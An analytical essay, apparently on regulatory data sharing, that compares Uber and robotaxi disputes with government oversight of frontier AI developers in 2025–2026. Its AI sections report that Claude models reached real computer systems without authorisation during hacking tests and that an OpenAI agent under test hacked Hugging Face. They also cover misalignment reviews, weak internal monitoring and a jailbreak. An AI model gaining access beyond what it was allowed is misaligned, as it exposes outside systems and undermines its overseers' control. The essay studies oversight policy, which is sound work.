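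Federal crash reports show why officials can receive a lot of data and learn little from it. Companies reported nearly 2,000 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2025, but they can mark important details as confidential, such as the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. The figures also aren't adjusted for distance. If one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 5 in 1 million, the first has eight times as many crashes but less than half as many per mile.

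The operators were talking to consultants whose client might soon regulate them, so their refusal to commit may have been a bargaining position. Buckley and colleagues also summarised the five interviews together, which hides any differences between the companies. Still, the refusal is more informative than a promise of openness would have been, because an operator can make such a promise in an interview without being bound by it.

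### What San Francisco residents asked for

Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 public comments to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) about paid robotaxi rides in San Francisco. Several people demanded incident data. One wanted the companies to share all their safety data with the city, as the transit agency did for its buses. Another complained that city agencies had to rely on social media to find out what the cars had done.

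Yet Nordhoff's automated count found no sentences about transparency. The program only counted sentences containing at least two terms from a list that included "lack of transparency" and "share data", and few people use two in one sentence. It also found no sentences about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes several. The quotations show that some residents wanted data, but the count can't be used to estimate how many.

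The commenters were not a random sample of the city either. Most had apparently encountered the cars from the outside, and few reported riding in one. Two of the quoted commenters demanded a "robust and independent reporting system" in nearly the same words, so some people may have copied a campaign's template.

Other residents worried about the data the cars were collecting. Some feared that the cars' cameras and microphones would be used to surveil people, including those seeking abortions. A city that obtained more of this data might reassure residents who want oversight but alarm those who fear surveillance.

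### Why companies withhold data

For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who worked with crash and near-miss data at 12 organisations developing automated vehicles. All 12 saw benefits in sharing this data. One thought it was crazy how many cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. But most were unwilling to make their own data public.

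The interviewees worried mainly that sharing data would help their competitors. A collection of near misses can reveal what a company considers dangerous, how its sensors and software work, and where the software fails. One engineer's team, for example, had learned to search its recordings for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision. A competitor with the team's labelled data could learn this without doing the work. The interviewees also worried that the data would raise questions about who was liable for a crash.

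Privacy seemed to matter less. Most of the interviewees' companies already blurred faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be an excuse for not sharing. This testimony is more convincing than a company's public statement because it undermines an argument the interviewees' employers could use. But the researchers recruited the interviewees through their professional networks, and most were engineers and researchers rather than the executives and lawyers who deal with regulators. Companies might also be more willing to share data confidentially with a city than to publish it.

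Cities cannot always promise confidentiality, because public-records laws may force them to release the data they receive. In 2014 New York City released records of about 173 million taxi trips in response to a public-records request. The city had disguised the taxis' licence numbers so weakly that a programmer soon recovered them.

Trade-secret law gives companies only limited protection. In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) cite a ruling that a company could not use the federal trade-secrets statute to stop Massachusetts from releasing documents under its public-records law. They also argue that governments could require incident data without compensating companies, partly because the companies knew they were entering a heavily regulated industry. If they are right, governments can require companies to hand over data but cannot always promise to keep it secret, which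 makes companies less willing to share it voluntarily.

Companies also fear selective publicity, because a robotaxi that blocks a bus may make the news when a human driver who does the same seldom would. Their own disclosures are selective too. They publish favourable safety statistics, yet Buckley and colleagues found that none of them had been entirely transparent about the software errors behind publicised incidents.

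### New York's trip records

On 9 October 2014 New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission asked Uber for records of its trips since April, La Ferla (2015) reported in *5 of 6 Uber bases suspended in New York City*. The commission wanted dates, times, pick-up locations and licence numbers. Uber refused, arguing that the data was commercially sensitive and that sharing it could violate drivers' privacy, according to Engadget's *New York City suspends five Uber hubs until they divulge trip info* (2015). Uber also cited the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

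In January 2015 New York City's taxi tribunal suspended five of Uber's six bases, the licensed businesses that dispatch its cars. Uber could still operate through the sixth and faced fines of only $200 per base, according to City A.M.'s *Uber has five out of six bases in New York City suspended*. The city lifted the suspension within two days. The threat to Uber's licences probably mattered more than the fines.

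The city had meanwhile begun requiring every company that dispatched for-hire cars, not only Uber, to submit trip records regularly. The rules took effect on 31 December 2014 and at first required monthly submissions, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *TLC Launches For-Hire Vehicle Trip Record Submission Process* (2015).

Uber's concern about losing control of the data was reasonable. Later that year the news site FiveThirtyEight obtained data on millions of Uber pick-ups from April to September 2014 through a public-records request and published it. The data didn't name riders, but it showed competitors where and when Uber was busy.

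Uber and the city remained hostile after data sharing became mandatory. Uber campaigned against Mayor de Blasio's proposed cap in July 2015, months after the new reporting rules took effect. The city later used trip records to design its 2018 minimum pay rule, which gave Uber and Lyft more reason to fear what a regulator might do with their data.

### Los Angeles and the privacy of scooter riders

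In 2018 Los Angeles made data sharing a condition of its permits for rental scooters and bicycles. Companies had to use the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a standard format for sending vehicle data to a city. They reported the start and end of each trip in real time and the route within 24 hours. The city said it needed the data to catch companies that exceeded their fleet limits or let customers ride in prohibited areas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. suspends Uber's permit to rent out electric scooters and bikes* (2019).

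Eight companies had permits in Los Angeles, and a city spokeswoman said that all except Uber were following the rules. Uber's scooter and bicycle subsidiary, Jump, refused to send real-time data, so the city suspended its permit in October 2019. *L.A. Wins Round One in Battle With Uber Over Privacy and Data* (Brasuell, 2020) reports that a hearing officer upheld the suspension the following February. Uber sued in March 2020, saying it had sought a compromise for 18 months, according to *Uber sues LA over ride-share privacy* (Bicycle Retailer, 2020). Uber transferred Jump to a competitor, Lime, that May. The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether the data requirement was lawful.

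The city was also urging California regulators to require similar data from Uber and Lyft cars throughout the state, so Uber may have been worried about more than scooters. But Lyft had the same reason to resist and, according to the city, complied. Neither the data requirement nor a stake in ride-hailing fully explains why Uber fought.

Uber's privacy argument was self-serving but could still be right. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had no commercial interest in scooters, made a similar argument on behalf of a rider named Justin Sanchez. The ACLU's support shows that the argument deserved attention, but it is weak evidence about Uber's motives.

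Uber's proposed compromise is better evidence of what it wanted. According to the security company Sophos, Uber offered to share data with a delay. This would stop anyone from following a rider live, but the city could still store the trip data and work out later where someone had been. The delay could also give Uber time to challenge individual requests. The offer therefore fits a wish to limit the city's control at least as well as a wish to protect riders.

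Sanchez's complaint argued that the city could combine the scooter data with other information to identify riders and their trips to sensitive places. It cited research in which programmers could identify half the people in a dataset from two random points. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022). Judge Hurwitz wrote that Sanchez had voluntarily given his location to the scooter companies, so he had no reasonable expectation of privacy when they passed it to the city. A scooter's location data also reveals much less about a person than a phone's, because each trip may have a different rider.

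The court ruled before either side had presented evidence, so it did not decide how easily someone could identify riders from the data. Technologists and urban planning experts supporting Sanchez disputed a lower court's finding that the data was anonymous (Albert, 2021, *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case*). The ruling therefore shows that the city could lawfully collect the data, but not that doing so was safe for riders.

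Courts may rule differently when a company defends its own records. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb to hand over large amounts of data about its hosts, finding that the law probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The city and Airbnb settled the following year and agreed on narrower reporting. A city may therefore have to show that it needs the data it requests, even if the company's customers cannot object.

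### Uber's deception of inspectors

In March 2017, The New York Times revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to avoid officials who were checking whether its drivers were operating illegally. Within days, Uber said it would stop using the software against regulators. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and Portland, Oregon, began its own investigation.

Portland's transport bureau found that Uber evaded its inspectors in December 2014, when it was operating without permission. The bureau found no evidence that Uber continued after the city legalised its service in 2015. This suggests that the deception resulted from the conflict over Uber's legal status rather than causing it. But Uber did not tell the city, which learned of the evasion from a newspaper more than two years after it happened.

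The revelation also damaged Uber's relations elsewhere. When Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, it complained partly about how Uber had explained the software. The regulator doubted what the company told it, even without proof that Uber had deceived London's inspectors.

Deceiving a city can leave it worse informed than withholding data, because a city that receives no data knows what it is missing. Portland's inspectors had ordered rides to check on Uber independently, and the deception made those checks unreliable too. Like Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash, it gave officials reason to doubt the company's other statements. Even an honest report from Uber would have been less useful until officials found a new way to verify it.

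### Custodians, aggregation and standard formats

Goedicke and colleagues compared how four governments obtained data from tests of automated vehicles. The table describes the rules they reviewed, which predate California's 2026 changes.

| Government | What companies had to provide | How useful it was |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Data from an onboard recorder in a format the government approved | The government could check it against sensors in the test area |
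| Sweden | Incident reports within a year, with details the company considered relevant | Companies decided much of what the government learned |
| California | Public reports of collisions and of failures that required a human to take over | Many of Waymo's descriptions repeated the same vague phrase |
| Massachusetts | Non-proprietary test information for a state working group | Some reports described difficult conditions, but the crash reports were vague |

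Publishing reports may make them vaguer, because competitors and journalists can read them. Goedicke and colleagues suggest that sharing data with a smaller group could help. The Massachusetts reports offer little support for this, since many of them were vague too.

They also recommend that a third party hold the data, as in American aviation, where the non-profit MITRE collects and shares safety information. The third party could remove names and decide who may see which records. This arrangement would suit a national study of near misses better than a local complaint, because removing the company's name achieves little in a city with only one robotaxi company, and a fire chief needs to know which car blocked a fire engine and where.

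Aggregating data lets a company report how many pedestrians its cars passed without sharing their images, but totals and averages can also hide the events a city cares about most. If 99 cars stop for two minutes each and one blocks a fire station for an hour, the average stop lasts only about 2.6 minutes. The CPUC now requires robotaxi companies that provide more than 300 passenger trips a quarter to report details of individual stoppages.

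Standard formats make data easier to share and compare. One such format, MDS, is now overseen by the Open Mobility Foundation, a non-profit whose members include cities, transport companies and software vendors. The foundation supported Los Angeles in the Sanchez case, so privacy campaigners may not consider it neutral. NACTO recommends MDS for robotaxis, partly because cities can use it to send information to companies, such as areas to avoid during an emergency. Access to this information gives companies a practical reason to use the format.

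But a better format does not give a company a reason to reveal its failures. NACTO expects robotaxi companies to withhold most of the data cities want unless a formal rule requires them to share it. It suggests that cities ask for data when a company needs approval for a charging site. Cities that cannot require data can still gather some from residents' complaints, video footage and police crash forms with a box for robotaxis.

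### Whether sharing causes trust

When sharing data is voluntary, companies choose which cities receive it, so good relations with those cities do not prove that sharing improved relations. Suppose a company shares data with 40 of the 50 cities that already trust it and 10 of the 50 that do not. Then 80 per cent of the cities that receive data trust the company, compared with 20 per cent of the others, even if sharing has no effect on trust.

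In Arizona, voluntary data sharing followed good relations between companies and the state. No state law requires companies to report data on automated vehicles, but officials ask them to report serious crashes and other events likely to attract attention. The state checks its records against federal data every month. It had welcomed the industry since 2015, so companies had little reason to expect it to use their reports against them. This fits the earlier finding that companies report voluntarily when doing so harms them less than staying silent.

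Pittsburgh's experience supports the opposite causal direction, that sharing data affects trust, because the city's good relations with Uber worsened after the company failed to provide the data officials expected. Trust may therefore encourage a company to share at first, and the company's later conduct may determine whether that trust lasts. The Phoenix airport official who came to trust Waymo may have done so because the company corrected faults rather than because it shared information about them.

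When a company must share data to keep its licence, its compliance is weak evidence that it trusts the regulator. New York obtained Uber's records by threatening its licences, and the two were fighting again within months. Seven companies apparently followed the Los Angeles rules without a similar fight, but they may have done so only to keep their permits.

Mandatory sharing is a better test of whether data creates trust, because the company cannot choose to share only with cities it already trusts. Researchers could compare cities that introduce the same requirement in different years, recording relations before and after. They could measure whether companies start volunteering information beyond the requirement, and whether officials respond to similar incidents with narrower restrictions. If neither changes, the data may still help a city enforce its rules, but it probably does not increase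 trust between the city and the company.

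## Frontier AI developers and the governments that oversee them

Frontier AI developers have a much shorter history with governments than Uber or Waymo, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026. In the United States, the federal government has forced one developer to withdraw models, states write safety laws and sue developers, and local governments decide where data centres may go. A developer can therefore be on good terms with one level of government while fighting another, as Uber and Waymo have been.

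### Washington's review, ban and accord

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The Trump administration had opposed licensing AI models, but Mythos pushed it towards some kind of review. In May the president cancelled the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to an article in Just Security. He signed a revised order on 2 June. Under its voluntary framework, the government can review a model for up to 30 days before release, mainly for dangerous cyber abilities. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the order expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

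Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public, including Americans, until 1 July. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had apparently prompted the ban. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) argued that the episode showed the need for a more stable regulatory system.

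On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company objected to making such vetting permanent, Stratfor reported. The administration let OpenAI launch the model broadly on 8 July. Also on 26 June, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to supply Mythos 5 to a few approved organisations.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covered as unknown to outsiders. Conner had already called the framework "voluntary" in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The centre is a progressive think tank that often criticises Trump, but Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have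 been legitimate. He objected mainly to a president deciding such cases in secret and without clear authority from Congress.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president described the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering making the commitments binding.

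In December the companies agreed on dates for these commitments, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | December 2026 |
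| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

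The companies signed the accord three months after the government had forced one of them to withdraw its best models, so their signatures are only weak evidence of trust. Actions beyond the accord's terms, such as letting the auditors publish criticism, would be better evidence.

### What an outside reviewer learned at Anthropic

The fullest record of disclosure by a frontier developer comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR also reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the chance of a catastrophe from its models is low.

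| METR's review | What METR saw | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research | The report and other non-public material | Risk was very low, but the report's evidence did not establish this |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited abilities |
| November 2026, on automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

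In the May review, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

The October review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence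 suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

By November METR had much more access. On 15 October Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In its public risk report, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

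The public statement was literally true, but it left out how close the company was to doubling its speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on evidence that the public could not see.

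METR's access also gave Anthropic new information. In July the company had disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside reviewer can therefore make a company search its own records more thoroughly.

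But METR is not a regulator and cannot withdraw a permit, so Anthropic risked less by being open with it than Cruise would have by being open with California's DMV. Anthropic has also published unflattering facts. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's admissions in its own risk report include a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

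### State laws and lawsuits

The states' rules are public, unlike the federal framework. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

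California defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does a model deceiving its developer in certain dangerous ways. A model breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not count, so a developer could have no clear duty to report a serious failure.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Under the version she agreed with legislators, companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These requirements were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it was too early to know how companies would respond.

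State attorneys general were already suing OpenAI under other laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October. The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. These suits concern harm to individual users rather than the catastrophic risks covered by the new laws.

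The federal government has repeatedly tried to take away states' power to regulate AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to use federal broadband money to pressure states. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so overriding these laws still depends on the courts or Congress.

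Anthropic has argued both for state laws and for overriding parts of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company played a key role in passing SB 53 and wanted a stronger version. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a draft leaked in October 2026 showed Anthropic had proposed a federal bill that would preempt significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A company may sincerely want strong rules and still prefer one national set to fifty state ones, but the proposal is also venue shifting, like Uber's against Austin.

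### Local power over data centres

Cities have almost no say over AI models. California's SB 53 preempts recent city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Local governments do have power over the data centres where companies train and run the models, because these centres need land, water and often new power supplies.

In 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, began powering a data centre in Memphis with gas turbines that had no air permits. It argued that temporary turbines did not need them. Local campaigners published aerial images that they said showed 35 turbines. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15, after the data centre had been running for months. This resembles Uber's early launches, when the company also claimed that the usual rules did not apply.

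Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre in September 2025. The property developer sued within days, and the township settled the following month, accepting the project in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for fire services, farmland and the community. OpenAI and Oracle announced that the site was for them only after the settlement, so the township had negotiated over a frontier developer's data centre without that developer publicly taking part.

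The city council of Chandler, Arizona, voted 7 to 0 against a data centre in December 2025. Former US senator Kyrsten Sinema had urged city officials to accept it while they could still influence the terms, arguing that federal preemption was coming. Chandler had been one of the places most welcoming to Waymo's cars. The contrast suggests that residents' view of a project can matter more than a city's general attitude to technology companies.

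These cases resemble Santa Monica's dispute over charging lots more than the disputes over robotaxis themselves. A council can reduce a data centre's noise, but blocking its construction does not make an AI model safer, because the developer can train the model elsewhere.

### How the explanations fit the record

Anthropic announced Mythos's dangerous abilities, held back the model and published long risk reports, yet Washington forced it to withdraw two models. This is evidence against a simple version of the information-sharing explanation, in which disclosure reliably earns a developer more lenient treatment than its competitors. But Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Department of Defense since February over its contract for classified work, and the department was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Officials may have treated the company harshly because of that dispute,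 so the case cannot show what disclosure alone does.

OpenAI's launch is some evidence that early engagement helps. The company showed the government its plans and waited 12 days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. Anthropic's models were unavailable to the public for 19 days, and its customers lost a service they were already using. However, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and fear of a similar order may have produced both the early contact and the quick agreement.

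Political economy explains less here than it does for robotaxis, because no group has played the role that taxi drivers played in New York. The main division in Washington has been between officials worried about security and those worried about slowing American companies. Industry was also divided. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described companies that had bet heavily on Trump's light approach, some of which now missed the previous administration's rules. Another Just Security article argued that companies often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest and that the June order might give both industry and the White House more power. The June ban is hard to reconcile with complete capture by industry, but outsiders cannot test for subtler favouritism while the framework is secret.

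Anthropic's draft bill fits the preemption explanation. But that explanation also predicts that the company would disclose less to the states, and researchers do not yet have the reports needed to check this. Anthropic gave METR more information that autumn, although METR has no connection with state enforcement.

Harm explains the attorneys general's suits well, since they concern injuries that have already occurred. It also changed OpenAI's conduct. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent under test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its systems. In the order against Anthropic, by contrast, the government acted on what the models might do. For frontier AI, the harm explanation therefore has to include feared harm, which makes it harder to test because officials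 can disagree about the danger even when no harm has occurred.

The explanation based on the regulator's style best fits the events of June. Washington relied on persuasion, suddenly used a drastic sanction, and then got OpenAI's agreement by asking. The enforcement pyramid would predict this order, but we cannot tell from one episode how much the companies cooperated because of the sanction and how much for their own reasons. The tax experiments also suggest that companies may hide more from Washington if they see it as unfair.

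### Where the comparison with robotaxis breaks

A fire crew can see a robotaxi blocking its engine, but Anthropic found its four hacking incidents by searching its own records. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set containing the fourth incident, from January 2026. In August it broadened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as severe. A regulator could not have done this search without the company's records, and to check the result it would have to trust one of the company's models or search again with a different model.

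Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, if a state would discover one unreported incident in a hundred and the penalty for each is $1 million, a company would report an incident only if reporting it cost $10,000 or less. Lost customers or a new restriction on its models could easily cost the company far more.

Outsiders can see some hazards. Hugging Face was a separate company with its own engineers, and government testers can also find faults, as when the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. But outsiders mostly see the failures that reach them, and the failures that stay inside a developer may be the best warning of worse ones to come.

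Geography matters less for releasing a model than for running a robotaxi service. Waymo could leave Boston until last, but a developer usually releases a model online to most of the world at once. It can block most users in a country, but blocking a single city would do little to protect residents from someone elsewhere using the model in an attack. Because models aren't released city by city, researchers also can't make the comparisons between cities that make the evidence on Uber useful.

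A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take the model back. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at other points, but they cannot rely on the developer to regain control of the model. A regulator could keep Waymo off the freeways after its first fix failed, but it could not withdraw a model whose weights had been released.

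Robotaxi regulators also learn from many small failures. AI catastrophes would ideally never happen, so a record without one is weak evidence of safety. If a developer had released 20 models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent risk, a regulator could not rule out a risk of about 14 per cent per release at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In practice, the risk differs between releases. METR judged Anthropic's risk low mainly because its models had limited abilities, and that reason weakens as models become more capable.

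Smaller incidents can help if they resemble the dangerous ones. The Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake connected them to the real internet. The incidents are therefore good evidence about faulty test environments, but weaker evidence about whether a model would deliberately escape from a sound one.

Governments overseeing AI developers may need to keep information secret for national security, which city regulators seldom have to do. For example, publishing a test for dangerous hacking skills could help attackers. But that is not a reason to withhold the types of model covered, the deadline for a decision or the route of appeal. Anthropic's redactions had a commercial purpose. A reviewer needs to distinguish commercial reasons from security ones, since otherwise a company could cite national security to protect a trade secret,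 or a government could cite it to avoid embarrassment.

The federal government is also both a customer and an opponent of the AI companies it oversees. A city in a dispute with Waymo, by contrast, has no military contract it can cancel to put pressure on the company. When the Department of Defense and the Commerce Department act against the same company in the same year, outsiders can't easily tell whether the government is making safety policy or bargaining over contract terms.

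### Reporting duties with penalties for omission

Legislators could widen SB 53's list of incidents to include unauthorised access to outside systems and serious failures of internal monitoring, even if no one is hurt. A company that reported promptly would face a small penalty or none. The penalty would be much larger for omitting a fact that would change the regulator's assessment, because a prompt report can still leave out the worst part, as Cruise's did.

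The penalty should also cover misleading interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's account of a critic's complaints, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. A regulator with the transcripts could have judged that explanation for itself, so the duty should include the underlying records as well as a summary.

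However, such a law could punish companies that look harder for incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. The first searches thoroughly, finds all ten and reports nine. The second barely searches, finds two and reports both. A penalty for leaving out known incidents would fall only on the first developer, even though the public knows about nine of its incidents and only two of the second developer's.

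A duty to search to a set standard would reduce this problem, as would immunity for incidents that a company finds late but reports at once. Neither would solve it, because regulators would need to know what a reasonable search looks like for a new kind of model. The size of the fines matters too. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. A fine that small will change little unless it comes with publicity or the loss of some permission.

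### Graduated permission

Regulators could give permission in stages, following the example of GPT-5.6's release. A developer would first supply a new model to vetted users, then to the public once it had met published conditions. The regulator could restrict particular abilities, such as hacking, without withdrawing the whole model. This would give Washington the intermediate sanctions it lacked in June. California's new rules similarly let the DMV bar Waymo from freeways while still allowing it on ordinary streets.

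The most serious danger is that the government would grant or withhold permission to reward friends and punish critics. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly treats one political party, but not the other, as a trusted partner before an election. A president might also demand changes to a model's answers about politics. The harm could be wider than when a city distorts transport by favouring one taxi company, because a government that controls access to the best AI models could distort public debate and much of the economy.

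For this reason, courts may also limit such a system. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but that any licensing of them should include free-speech protections. These could include clear standards, a short deadline and a quick appeal in which the government must justify a refusal. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn a decision. These safeguards would make abuse harder but could slow an urgent restriction, so the law would probably need to let the government restrict a model for a few days before having to defend its decision.

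Requiring permission to release a model would still leave some risks uncovered. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during testing, when the models ran without the safeguards used in released versions. Governments would also need rules on test environments and internal use, and the developer would hold nearly all the evidence about whether it followed them.

### Auditors the company does not choose

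The accord lets each company hire its own auditor, the same arrangement that led to reports that understated pollution in Gujarat. Under a scheme closer to the one that worked there, the companies would pay into a common fund, an independent body would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat some of their tests.

METR has shown that an evaluator can criticise a company that invited it in. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and October and disclosed in November that the company had redacted important material. But it agreed each time that the risk was low. It may have been right, but the public cannot check the withheld evidence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has close social ties to AI company staff, too few people, and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to leave it.

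The main difficulty with independent assignment is finding auditors who are both impartial and skilled. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to disqualify itself under the rules for financial auditors, but few other groups have comparable skills. Gujarat, by contrast, had dozens of audit firms to choose from. If the strictest rules exclude the people who understand frontier models, a company might get an impartial auditor who overlooks the most important faults.

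A government could start with the changes that require fewer new experts. It could let companies nominate several qualified auditors, then choose among them and pay those it selects from the common fund. The auditor would decide what to publish, subject to a separate check for security secrets, and someone outside the company should rule on commercial redactions. Auditors would still have some social ties to developers, but losing favour with one developer would harm them less.

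Companies may show less to an auditor imposed on them than they show METR. Legal powers to demand documents can make up for some of the lost openness, but an auditor has to know which documents to ask for. The access Anthropic gave METR in October would be a useful minimum for any mandatory scheme, since the company has already shown it can provide that much.

### A preserved role for states

Congress could set national rules for testing and releasing models while leaving states the power to require incident reports, protect employees who raise concerns and sue over harm to residents. Under SB 53, California can already let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, in which case the company would write one report for both governments.

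Giving states a role would also create a second place to send warnings. A federal administration might ignore sound evidence from a company it was angry with, or evidence against a company whose models it relied on. State officials have different voters and interests. State attorneys general have sued OpenAI, which shows that state officials will act while the federal government prefers persuasion.

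Opponents can fairly reply that a model is even more clearly a national product than a robotaxi is. If California banned a dangerous ability and Texas required companies to offer it, a developer would need a different version of its model for each state. If it followed the stricter rule everywhere, Californians would in effect decide what Texans could use. Few states could afford experts able to judge the most advanced models, and none can routinely see the classified intelligence that might explain a federal decision.

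These objections are strong against fifty separate systems for approving models but weak against laws on reporting, honesty and injury. A developer does not need a different model in each state to describe an incident truthfully, so Congress could preempt state decisions on whether to allow a model's release and leave the other state laws in place. But the federal framework is still unpublished and the accord is voluntary. If Congress overrode the state laws before replacing them, it would remove the only public and binding rules that American governments have written specifically for catastrophic risks from frontier AI.
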